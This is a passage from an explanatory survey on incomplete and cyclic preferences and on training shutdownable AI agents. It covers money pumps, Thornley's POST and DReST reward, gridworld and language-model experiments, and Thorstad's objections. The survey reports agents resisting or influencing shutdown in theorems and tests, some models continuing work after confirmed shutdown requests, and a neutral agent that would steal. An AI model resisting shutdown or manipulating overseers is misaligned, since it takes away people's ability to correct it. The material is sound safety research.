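EUᵢ(X) ≥ EUᵢ(Y) for every utility function uᵢ in the set

It prefers X if, in addition, at least one function gives X a strictly higher expected utility.

Suppose an AI agent books flights and has two utility functions, one for the traveller's schedule and one for the budget. Flight A leaves at a good time but costs a lot. A− is the same flight with a longer layover and a booking fee. Flight B is cheap but leaves at dawn.

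| Option | Schedule | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A− | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

A scores higher than A− on both schedule and budget. B scores lower than either of them on schedule but higher on budget, so the agent has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that any agent that satisfies the other standard axioms, with continuity weakened, can be represented by a set of utility functions, provided the set of prizes is compact, as every finite set is. The weaker continuity condition is roughly that if a preference holds all along a sequence of lotteries, it also holds for the lottery that the sequence approaches. Ordinary continuity fails in the flight example. A is better than A−, which is better than no flight at all, which scores (0, 0), so ordinary continuity requires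 some chance of A, with no flight otherwise, that is exactly as good as A−. No such chance exists, because the agent prefers A− when the chance of A is at most 50%, prefers the lottery when it is at least about 83%, and in between neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Details like this matter, since Aumann (1964) had to correct one of his own theorems, which was false as stated but true for preferences defined by finitely many linear functions.

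The representing set is unique only in a qualified sense, as Dubra and colleagues note. Adding the average of the schedule and budget scores as a third function does not change the represented preferences, because an option that scores higher on both also has a higher average. But if the average replaced the two scores, A and B would each score 2 and A− would score 1.5, so the agent would prefer B to A− instead of having a gap between them.

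The model also implies an answer to a disputed question about lotteries. Suppose one coin toss gives A on heads and B on tails, and another gives B on heads and A− on tails. However the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two results. But the first toss has expected scores of (2, 2) and the second (1.75, 1.75), so the agent prefers the first. Some philosophers think the agent may decline to rank the tosses, because it already knows that it won't prefer either result. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that it must prefer the first. They say an agent should care about the considerations behind a ranking, such as money and fulfilment in a choice between law and poetry, and that these can favour one lottery overall even when they leave every pair of outcomes unranked.

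### Choosing when nothing is best

Incomplete preferences don't determine a choice, so the model needs a separate choice rule. The simplest, called maximality, permits any option that no other option on the menu beats. The agent may pick A or B when the menu is A, A− and B, and may pick either option when the menu is A− and B.

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), first circulated in 1986, proposed the more conservative rule of keeping the status quo unless an alternative is better. Bewley's agent faces events whose odds nobody knows, so it has a set of probability distributions along with a single utility function. It prefers X to Y if X has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. The flight numbers also work for this version, with 3 and 1 as the expected utilities of A under two forecasts.

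Bewley used his model to explain why people who disagree rarely bet. If each has a range of probabilities for an event, they bet only when one person's lowest probability is above the other's highest. He admits that keeping the status quo is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from rationality, and argues only that it is compatible with acting rationally.

Bewley's model allows incomplete preferences because it requires one option to be at least as good as another under every distribution. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) contrasts this with a model in which a single favourable distribution is enough, which restores completeness but loses transitivity. In the flight example, A− would be at least as good as B (on schedule) and B at least as good as A (on budget). Transitivity would then make A− at least as good as A, but A− is worse than A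 on both.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Under maximality, an agent that holds A may swap it for B and then swap B for A−, which leaves it half a point worse off on each score. An agent that follows Bewley's rule avoids this loss because it refuses the first swap.

This pump is non-forcing, but Gustafsson argues that it still shows that one of the two swaps is a mistake. It can't be the second, because A is gone by then and a rational agent ignores sunk costs. The underlying principle, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. He concludes that the first swap must be the mistake. Whether it was a mistake can't depend on what the agent does later, so it is a mistake even if the agent stops at B.

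The agent should therefore be cautious. It should take what is on offer rather than continue if continuing might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better. This caution protects it from the first pump and exposes it to another, the Precaution Money Pump. Let A−− be a still worse version of A, at (2, 0), and B− a worse version of B, at (0.5, 2.5). The agent holds A, and the trader makes four offers in turn, ending the game as soon as the agent accepts one: A−, then A−−, then B, then B−. The agent works backwards:

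1. At the last offer it has a gap between keeping A and taking B−, so it might do either.
2. At the third offer, refusing might therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything better than B. It would take B.
3. At the second offer it has a gap between A−− and B, so it might take either.
4. At the first offer, refusing might lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't lead to anything better than A−. It takes A−.

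The agent must now give up A for A− at the first step, even though it could have kept A by refusing four times. However, the argument depends on many premises, including separability and the claim that caution is required. Francis and Gustafsson themselves say that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

### The push towards complete preferences

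*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) makes a different argument, about what agents will do rather than what rationality requires. In its example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. So if they can't swap mushroom directly for pepperoni, they can get stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni.

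The pair behaves like one agent with two utility functions, and the three toppings have the same structure as the flights (mushroom is A−, pepperoni is A and anchovy is B). Suppose the booking agent starts with A− or B, each with probability one half. If it holds A−, it gets an offer of B, and if it holds B, it gets an offer of A. It has four possible policies:

| Policy | Possible results, equally likely | Expected scores |
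|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | A− or B | (1.75, 1.75) |
| Accept both swaps | B or A | (2, 2) |
| Accept only B for A− | B | (1, 3) |
| Accept only A for B | A− or A | (2.75, 0.75) |

An agent that trades only for something it prefers refuses both swaps, but it would do better on both scores by accepting both. Accepting both leaves the chance of ending up with B unchanged and replaces the chance of A− with a chance of A. If one offer came up more often than the other, the agent could keep the chance of B fixed by accepting the more common offer only some of the time. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the agent has an incentive to commit to such a policy in advance. This commitment amounts to the complete ranking A over B over A−.

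They present this as a sketch and note that it is odd for the agent to consider only the present while trading but plan ahead when it makes the commitment. They suggest that the planning could come from someone else, such as a designer, or from the training process that shapes the agent.

### Are there coherence theorems?

AI safety researchers have often claimed that certain "coherence theorems" prove that an agent either maximises expected utility or risks pursuing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI agents that let people shut them down, replies that no such theorem exists.

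He bases his case on what the usual candidates state. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't be used to derive completeness. The remaining candidates, money pumps, are arguments whose premises one can reject.

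Thornley rejects separability. He suggests that an agent never choose an option worse than one it turned down earlier. An agent with this policy refuses A− after giving up A for B. It also escapes the Precaution Money Pump, because by the last offer it has already turned down B and so won't take B−. Refusing every offer therefore leads to A. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the policy never makes it act against a preference. It goes on to a later choice only if some option there is no worse than what it is giving up, so it always has at least one acceptable option.

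Gustafsson would call this policy honouring a sunk cost. But the policy only breaks ties between options that the agent doesn't rank, and the agent needs some way to choose between them. For software, a record of rejected options seems at least as good a tie-breaker as a random number, and it prevents a sure loss.

Thornley also replies to Wentworth and Lorell that refusing every trade that isn't an immediate improvement is only one possible rule. An agent that looks ahead can accept B to get A. An agent that can't look ahead doesn't notice what it is missing, so it has no incentive to change its preferences. In the table, an agent that chooses among whole policies only needs to rule out the first policy and remember which of the others it picked.

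This answers the argument that a capable agent will complete its own preferences. The suggestion about training is harder to dismiss, because a training process that rewards short-sighted agents for good results over many trades could produce complete preferences even if the agents never wanted them.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns Thornley's idea into a formal choice rule and proves theorems about it. It starts from Strong Maximality, a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). Under this rule, the agent eliminates every option that another one beats, and then every option that is exactly as good as an eliminated one. With transitive preferences, the second step eliminates no further options. Bradley wanted a rule that also works without transitivity, as long as no cycle of "at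 least as good" comparisons contains a strict preference.

Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans. At each moment the agent may follow a plan only if

- the plan survives Strong Maximality among the plans still open to it, and
- no acceptable plan that was open to it earlier was better.

In the first pump, the agent starts with three plans: keep A, swap to B and stop, or swap twice and end with A−. The third is worse than the first, so the agent may choose only the first or second. Suppose it swaps to B. A− now meets the first condition, because B isn't better than it, but fails the second, because A was available at the start and is better. The agent therefore stays with B, so it can end up with A or B but never A−.

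How much the rule guarantees depends on how the agent handles its future choices. Petersen proves that if a naive agent knows what each choice leads to, every plan it accepts at the start stays acceptable, and it never comes to accept a plan it would have rejected at the start. The result extends to chance events, provided their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

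A sophisticated agent needs the rule more, because it can't predict what it will choose later when it has a preference gap between the options. Petersen's agent solves the problem once for each option it might choose at that point, then compares the solutions. This can still fail under ordinary Strong Maximality, because working backwards compares only the options at each step and can miss a better plan elsewhere. The method succeeds under Dynamic Strong Maximality, even if the chance of an event depends on what the agent will do later, as when someone predicts its choice and acts on the prediction. A resolute agent is safe because it sticks to the plan it picked.

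These results, which all assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed, show that incomplete preferences don't by themselves lead to dominated strategies. Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions. In *Pick the sugar*, for example, Seamus Bradley uses a choice between a diving holiday and a safari to argue that agents with incomplete preferences can still choose rationally over time.

### Does the rule complete the preferences in practice?

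In the discussion of Petersen's post, Wentworth also objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that favour this plan. The rule would then complete the preferences at once instead of gradually.

The four policies in the table support him up to a point. Accepting both swaps fits the ranking A over B over A−. Accepting only B for A− fits a ranking with B on top, and accepting only A for B fits A over A− over B. Refusing both swaps is the only policy that fits no complete ranking with A above A−, and it is the policy the agent has to avoid. More generally, if an agent can randomise, and no mixture of plans beats the plan it follows, then that plan is the best one by some weighted average of its utility functions. In any single run, such an agent therefore acts as some expected utility maximiser would have.

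Petersen replies that a single run doesn't reveal which options the agent was free to choose. An agent that takes B today may take A from the same menu tomorrow. Calling it indifferent between A and B would explain both choices, but would wrongly imply that it will choose B next time if B is improved even slightly. This reply seems right for predicting behaviour over many separate problems.

Petersen's rule works less well for a designer who wants the agent never to move across a gap. Suppose the agent holds A− and can swap it for B and then B for A. Under the rule, it may finish with A or B, but not A−. So it always makes the first swap, although it has no preference between A− and B. If the gap was meant to make an AI system leave its off switch alone, a better result reachable by crossing the gap could still give the system a reason to interfere. Petersen agrees that the rule isn't enough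 for this purpose and that Thornley's proposal needs its other requirements too.

Petersen also considers surprises, where the agent takes a choice to be final and then receives an offer it hadn't thought possible. Say it chooses B over A and someone then unexpectedly offers A− for B. An extended version of the rule forbids A−, because the agent gave up something better. The agent must now choose B over A− every time, and to that extent its preferences have become complete. Petersen calls this effect trammelling and proves limits on it:

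- If the surprise brings no new options, the agent stays free to choose among all the options that were acceptable at the start.
- If it does bring new ones, the agent stays free to choose among at least as many options as there are comparability classes. These are groups of options such that the agent can compare any two within a group and none across groups.

The flights form two classes, {A, A−} and {B}, so the agent always remains free to choose between A and B, the best of each. The second limit assumes that options divide into such classes, but they often don't. Adding "no flight" at (0, 0) breaks the assumption, because the agent can compare it with both A and B but can't compare A with B. Both proofs also leave out chance events. For agents that know their decision problem in advance, Petersen relies more on the informal reply to Wentworth than on a theorem.

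In AI alignment, incomplete preferences are useful for modelling people, even if every AI agent ends up with complete preferences. An assistant that represents its user with a single utility function has to rank options that the user doesn't rank. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that a utility function describes what people want poorly, partly because their values may be impossible to measure on one scale. It also denies that rational agents, including AI systems, have to maximise expected utility.

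### What the model costs to compute

Choosing among 100 options with one utility function takes 100 evaluations and 99 comparisons. With ten functions it takes 1,000 evaluations, and finding every acceptable option can require comparing all 4,950 pairs on up to ten scores each. An agent that needs only one acceptable option can add up each option's ten scores and choose the option with the highest total, which is always acceptable. But if the agent weights the scores the same way every time, it has complete preferences again.

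Planning can take much more computation when preferences are incomplete. An agent with one utility function can solve each branch of a decision tree separately and keep only the best continuation. An agent with incomplete preferences has to keep every acceptable continuation, and combinations of acceptable choices can be unacceptable, as with refusing both swaps in the table. If a chance event has ten possible results and the agent has two acceptable continuations after each, it must compare 1,024 combined plans. It also has to remember its plan or the options it has turned down.

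Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that if the researcher can't decide which menus the agent faces, dropping completeness also makes it computationally hard to test whether observed choices fit the model.

The agent still satisfies transitivity, independence and the weaker form of continuity. If it also foresees its options and follows Petersen's rule, it never carries out a plan when a better one was available. However, its preferences no longer always determine its choice, so two copies of the booking agent with the same utility functions and information can book different flights without either making a mistake.

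## Training an agent to have incomplete preferences

Thornley hopes to give agents a preferential gap specifically between early and late shutdown. An agent with no preference about when people shut it down would have no reason to disable its off switch or to press it. Researchers have since trained simple agents towards this goal, which is a rare example of rewarding agents for violating an axiom of rational choice.

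### Why complete preferences make shutdown hard

Several theorems suggest that capable agents will often interfere with their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out one that Thornley published in 2024. It concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone presses it, or press it itself. The theorem assumes that the agent cares about what happens afterwards but not about whether it tampered with the button, that its preferences are transitive, and that it works backwards from its later choices. Such an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and presses the button itself if it prefers what follows a press.

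The agent is therefore safe only if it has no preference between the two. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between them, and adding one paperclip to either option would create a preference. If it instead has a preferential gap, it can still lack a preference after such a small improvement, which is why Thornley gives up completeness.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar prove a theorem about agents that maximise a reward learned in training. Training constrains such an agent only in situations it has met. If shutting down is best under some reward function in a new situation, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to gives another function that fits the training equally well. A sufficiently patient agent that maximises this second function won't shut down. The more states the agent can keep returning to,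 the smaller the share of reward functions that favour shutdown. Thorstad objects that this makes shutdown unlikely only if training is equally likely to produce any of the functions that fit it. Real models generalise, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

### No preference between different lengths

A trajectory is everything that happens from the agent's start until its shutdown, and its length is the time that takes. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

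- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

For example, the agent may prefer a long run that collects a coin worth 4 to a long run that collects a coin worth 2, but have no preference between either long run and a short run that collects a coin worth 2. The agent then has a preferential gap between the short run and each long run, like the booking agent's gaps between flight B and the two versions of flight A.

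Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random between lengths need not resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between guaranteed lengths. Whatever it does, shutdown could come early or late. Its options are lotteries over the same set of lengths, with different odds.

A preferential gap alone may not stop an agent from interfering with its off switch, so Thornley adds the condition that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. For example, if you are happy to let a spinning wheel choose your ice cream flavour, you won't pay the seller to bias the wheel. Together with some technical conditions, this implies what Thornley calls Neutrality: if one option is at least as good as another for every possible shutdown time, and better for at least one, the agent chooses it, whatever the odds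 of each shutdown time.

In Thornley's example, training has gone wrong and the agent cares only about paperclips:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for the case where shutdown comes early and the case where it comes late. It makes one fewer paperclip by resisting in each case, so it allows shutdown. Thornley expects most real cases to be similar, because an agent can't spend the same time and energy on both resisting shutdown and making paperclips. There are exceptions, such as an agent that happens to block the off switch by building its factory on top of it.

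Neutrality is silent when one option is better if shutdown comes early and the other is better if it comes late. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, for these cases. Write u(X | l) for the expected utility of option X given that the trajectory has length l. An ordinary agent multiplies each of these by the probability of l under X and adds them up. A Neutrality+ agent leaves out the probabilities and chooses X over Y whenever

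Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), summed over all the possible lengths

Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent can still invest. If it can earn either $1 now or $3 later if it is still running, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3. By rescaling the utilities for each length, designers can make the agent act as though late shutdown were much more likely than early shutdown, but it always acts as though it can't change those odds.

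### The DReST reward

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a reward for training agents to satisfy POST, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). They tested it in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square collecting coins until its time runs out. One square holds a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same board many times in a row and can't remember the earlier rounds. For a coin of value c in round i, the reward is

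λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here k is the number of possible lengths, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as in the current round, and m is the most it could have collected at that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the exponent in the third round is a − 1. The agent's reward is multiplied by 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11, if it has never chosen this length, by 1 if it has chosen each length once, and by 0.9 if it has already chosen this length twice. Dividing by m means that a short run collecting 2 out of a possible 2 earns as much as a long run collecting 4 out of 4.

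An agent with a memory could alternate between the lengths, but without a memory, the best it can do is choose at random. Over two rounds, an agent that collects everything available and always picks the same length earns 1 + 0.9^0.5, or about 1.949. If it instead picks each length with equal probability, it earns 1 in the first round and is equally likely to earn 0.949 in the second by repeating its choice or 1.054 by switching, for an average total of about 2.001. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of two or more rounds, the best policy picks all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

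A designer won't always know m, but a rough estimate may be enough. Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and made one coin worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. With λ = 0.9, the agents still chose each length at least about 11% of the time on average.

### What the trained agents did

Both scores used in these experiments follow from POST. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent picks each equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it chose.

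The first agents were lookup tables, and each learned a single board. On the main example board they scored 0.90 for usefulness and 0.99 for neutrality, compared with 0.94 and 0.20 for agents with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether neural networks would behave this way on boards not used in training. They used 976 boards for training, 96 for choosing settings and 200 for the final test. No test board was a rotation or reflection of a training board. They trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of similar problems and tested it on 1,000 others with more valuable coins.

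| Agent | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DReST | 1.00 | 0.97 |

An agent with a neutrality of 0.75 chooses one length about 79% of the time and the other about 21%. Thornley's argument requires only that the choice be appreciably random, so this would be enough.

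The gain in usefulness, 11% for PPO and about 17% for A2C, is surprising. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice stops the agents from memorising the training boards. The PPO agents with the ordinary reward did better in training (0.95 against 0.89), but their performance fell far more on new boards. Other ways of preventing memorisation might therefore help ordinary agents just as much.

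The usefulness score also leaves out any value an agent loses through its choice of length, because it takes that length as given. On the 1,000 test problems, the ordinary language model always pressed the button and took the more valuable coin. The DReST model did so 436 times and took the less valuable coin the other 564 times. Both models get the maximum usefulness score, although the DReST model collected less value.

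Agents were more neutral on new boards when they had trained on more varied ones. After 20 million steps, PPO agents trained on only the 34 original designs scored 0.52 for neutrality on the test boards, while those also trained on rotated, reflected and shifted copies scored 0.81.

### Random choice and missing preferences

Cullen and colleagues define having no preference as choosing at random, so a high neutrality score can't by itself distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. The language model's test problems come close to the small-improvement test for gaps. The coin behind the button was worth between 1 and 25 more than the other coin, yet the model's choices stayed near an even split on average. An agent that was indifferent at a difference of 1 should have taken the better coin at a difference of 20.

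But an agent with complete preferences over everything on the menu could behave the same way. DReST rewards the agent for the share of available coins it collects, and by that measure the best short run and the best long run are always equal. An agent that values shares could therefore be indifferent between them, although the value it puts on a coin would then change with the menu.

For shutdown, it is more important whether the agent would pay to change the odds of early shutdown, which neither kind of agent should do. Cullen and colleagues tested this with 100 prompts that let the language model influence when a human overseer shuts it down. In their example, leaving the overseer alone gives a 90% chance of early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of late shutdown with 46. Influencing the overseer gives a 25% chance of early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75% chance of late shutdown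 with 30. This raises the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5 but leaves the agent with fewer coins whenever shutdown happens, so a neutral agent should never do it.

The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. That is a large reduction, but 47% is roughly what tossing a coin would give. The DReST model had trained only on problems whose outcomes were certain, and it may have learned to split its choices between a "shorter" and a "longer" answer. Thornley's argument is meant to rule out this behaviour in competent agents, but a three-billion-parameter model may not be competent enough for the argument to apply. Cullen and colleagues leave proper tests of Neutrality+ for later work.

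The experiments show that DReST can train agents to choose randomly between lengths, and that this behaviour carries over to new toy problems. They don't establish that a capable agent would refuse to spend resources to delay its shutdown, because that depends on whether the behaviour extends from guaranteed outcomes to lotteries, and the only test of this had poor results.

### Thorstad's objections

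Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as the theorems suggest. When a person asks an agent to stop, the request is evidence that carrying on would end badly, so an agent that cares about the result may want to stop. An agent that respects people's wishes would also mind ignoring a request, contrary to the assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it tampers with the button. Thornley intends POST as a backstop for agents with bad goals, and an agent that cares only about paperclips would have neither reason to comply. But Thorstad replies that someone has to show that agents are likely to care so little about what people want.

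Current models mostly shut down when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions of AI agents and gave seven recent models a way to check that each request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases on three sets of tasks. Some carried on even after confirming the request, and said they wanted to finish the work. These results support Thorstad's view that resistance is uncommon, but they show that a clear and genuine request isn't always enough to make a model stop.

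Thorstad also objects to POST itself. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid their taxes, and so shouldn't pay. This reasoning is mistaken because it ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar example, in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. Refusing is a mistake because you prefer paying and keeping your windscreen to saving the $10 and losing the windscreen. A POST agent has no matching preference for late shutdown over early, so it makes no mistake by its own standards when it ignores how its actions affect the chance of early shutdown.

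This seems to answer the charge of bad reasoning, but Thorstad also objects to how much a neutral agent gives up. In a gridworld, it presses the delay button only half the time, however many coins lie behind it, so there is no limit to the number of coins it can lose. Thornley's own example shows a similar loss outside gridworlds. An agent that makes money for its user can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will make another $100 if nobody shuts it down first. Working carries a 1% risk of early shutdown and stealing a 99% risk. A neutral agent steals, because stealing brings more if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and more if it isn't ($102 rather than $101), although working would bring $100 on average and stealing only $3.

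Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft. That works for harms people notice and can repair, but less well if the first reckless act is a disaster. The July 2026 revision of the paper, a month after Thorstad's, still claims in its abstract that such agents can be both useful and shutdownable. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely serious resistance is and how well the alternatives work, including the proposal to give shutdown absolute priority over other goals.

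### Computing costs and consistency

Once trained, a Neutrality+ agent needs about as much computation as one that maximises expected utility. Both have to estimate how good each option is for each shutdown time, but the Neutrality+ agent doesn't need to estimate how likely each shutdown time is. Most of the extra computation is in training. Cullen and colleagues had their agents repeat each problem 32 times in a row. The PPO and A2C agents still overtook the ordinary ones on new boards within the first 10 million of their 100 million steps, but the language model took considerably longer than its ordinary counterpart to reach full usefulness.

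The agent's preferences are transitive. Thornley points out that they are even complete in deployment, since Neutrality+ ranks any two lotteries with the same possible lengths. The gaps in the agent's preferences matter in training, where the agent learns because of them to ignore the odds of each length.

The agent does violate independence, though. Suppose that leaving its off switch alone gives an 80% chance of early shutdown with $1 and a 20% chance of late shutdown with $6. Resisting gives a 20% chance of early shutdown with $1 and an 80% chance of late shutdown with $5. The agent leaves the switch alone. Now suppose that it faces this choice only if a coin lands heads, and that tails means a late shutdown with $1 for certain. Before the toss, a late shutdown brings $1.83 on average if the agent plans to leave the switch alone and $2.78 if it plans to resist, because resisting raises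 the share of late shutdowns that bring more than $1. Early shutdown brings $1 either way, so the agent prefers the plan to resist, but if the coin lands heads, it prefers to leave the switch alone.

The agent is therefore dynamically inconsistent, and it has a reason to bind itself before the toss, for example by building a robot that will resist on its behalf. In this example, with utility measured in dollars, it would bind itself if doing so cost less than about 47 cents. Thornley expects such commitments will usually require the agent to give up too much. Because a neutral agent won't give up anything extra to hide a commitment, people would have a good chance of noticing the commitment and shutting the agent down.

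## Allowing cycles and menu effects

An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no best option on a menu of all three, because whichever it picks, it prefers another. Unlike a preferential gap, which leaves several acceptable options, a cycle can leave none. A model that gives up transitivity therefore needs a different definition of a good choice.

### Cycles in groups and in single agents

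Suppose ten people rank three possible chatbot answers, A, B and C. Three rank them ABC, three BCA, three CAB and one CBA. Six of the ten then prefer A to B, six prefer B to C and seven prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each person's ranking is transitive. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described it in the eighteenth century.

A single agent's preferences can also form a cycle, even if it ranks all the prizes clearly. Suppose it prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give the better prize. Lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7, each amount with equal probability. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because in each pair the first lottery pays more in five of the nine possible combinations. An agent that maximised expected value would be indifferent, since all three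 pay $5 on average. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, defend this way of comparing lotteries and accept the resulting cycles.

A single agent may regard its cycle as a mistake and drop it once someone points it out. In the group, nobody has made a mistake, so the cycle will remain however carefully the members think. A chatbot can also give different people different answers, which doesn't help an agent choosing only for itself. A modeller often can't tell from choice frequencies which case applies. The three proportions here add up to 1.9, which is below the mixture test's limit of 2, so one agent whose ranking changes from day to day could also produce them.

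### The equilibrium lottery

One way to choose is to treat the preferences as a game. Two players each name an option in secret, and the payoff to the first is the probability that its option beats the other's, minus the probability that it loses. For the ten people, the payoffs to the player who picks the row are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

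A player who always names the same option loses to an opponent who expects it. A lottery with weights a, b and c on the three options avoids this if no reply has an advantage over it:

- Against A: −0.2b + 0.4c = 0, so b is twice c.
- Against B: 0.2a − 0.2c = 0, so a equals c.

The weights must add up to 1, so they are 1/4 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/4 for C. These weights also satisfy the condition for C, −0.4a + 0.2b = 0. In any cycle of three, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the largest weight because the margin between C and A is the largest.

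Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game has an equilibrium. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that the game's value is always zero, because both players face the same game. If one option beats all the others, the lottery gives it all the weight.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who proposed it independently in 1984 and studied it in more detail. Social choice theorists call the result a maximal lottery. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* that computer scientists also call it the von Neumann winner, and they use it to find the best AI models for each kind of prompt.

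Fishburn also supplied a utility theory for a single agent with such preferences. Instead of giving each outcome a number, it gives each pair of outcomes a number φ(x, y), with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). The agent prefers lottery p to lottery q if

Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y) > 0, summed over all pairs of outcomes

If φ(x, y) is always u(x) − u(y), this is ordinary expected utility. Otherwise the agent can violate both transitivity and independence. With the payoffs above as φ, the agent prefers A to B. But a coin toss between A and C beats one between B and C only 45% of the time, so the agent prefers the toss between B and C.

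The theory keeps completeness and continuity, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) lists two further conditions. Convexity requires an agent that prefers p to q also to prefer any mixture of the two to q. Symmetry requires the strength of a preference to be the same in both directions, with opposite signs. Brandl and Brandt prove that continuity and convexity are enough for consistent choice between menus, provided every menu includes all mixtures of its options. An agent that chooses a lottery from a menu still chooses it when the menu shrinks but includes that lottery, and an agent that chooses a lottery from each of two menus also chooses it from the two combined.

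Mixing doesn't have to involve chance. In one of Brandl and Brandt's examples, 100 delegates must choose between four proposals for a national budget. A beats B by 70 votes to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The equilibrium gives weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to A, B and C, and the delegates can divide the money in those proportions. Withdrawing the fourth proposal doesn't change this division. For groups, there is also a reason to prefer this rule to others. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that it is the only rule with two kinds of consistency. Two groups that reach the same result separately also reach it together, and adding near-copies of a proposal doesn't affect how the group treats the others.

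Brandl and Brandt also reply to the money pump argument by noting that the trader never offers the whole menu at once. An agent free to choose any mixture of A, B and C would take the equilibrium lottery and would not pay to exchange it for anything else. But if the agent then draws A, it prefers C again and may pay for it. To prevent this, either the draw must be final, as when a chatbot has already sent its answer, or the designer must make the agent keep what it draws.

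### What a single reward score loses

To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers usually show people pairs of responses and fit a reward model to their choices. The model gives each response y a single score r(y) and predicts that people prefer y to y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

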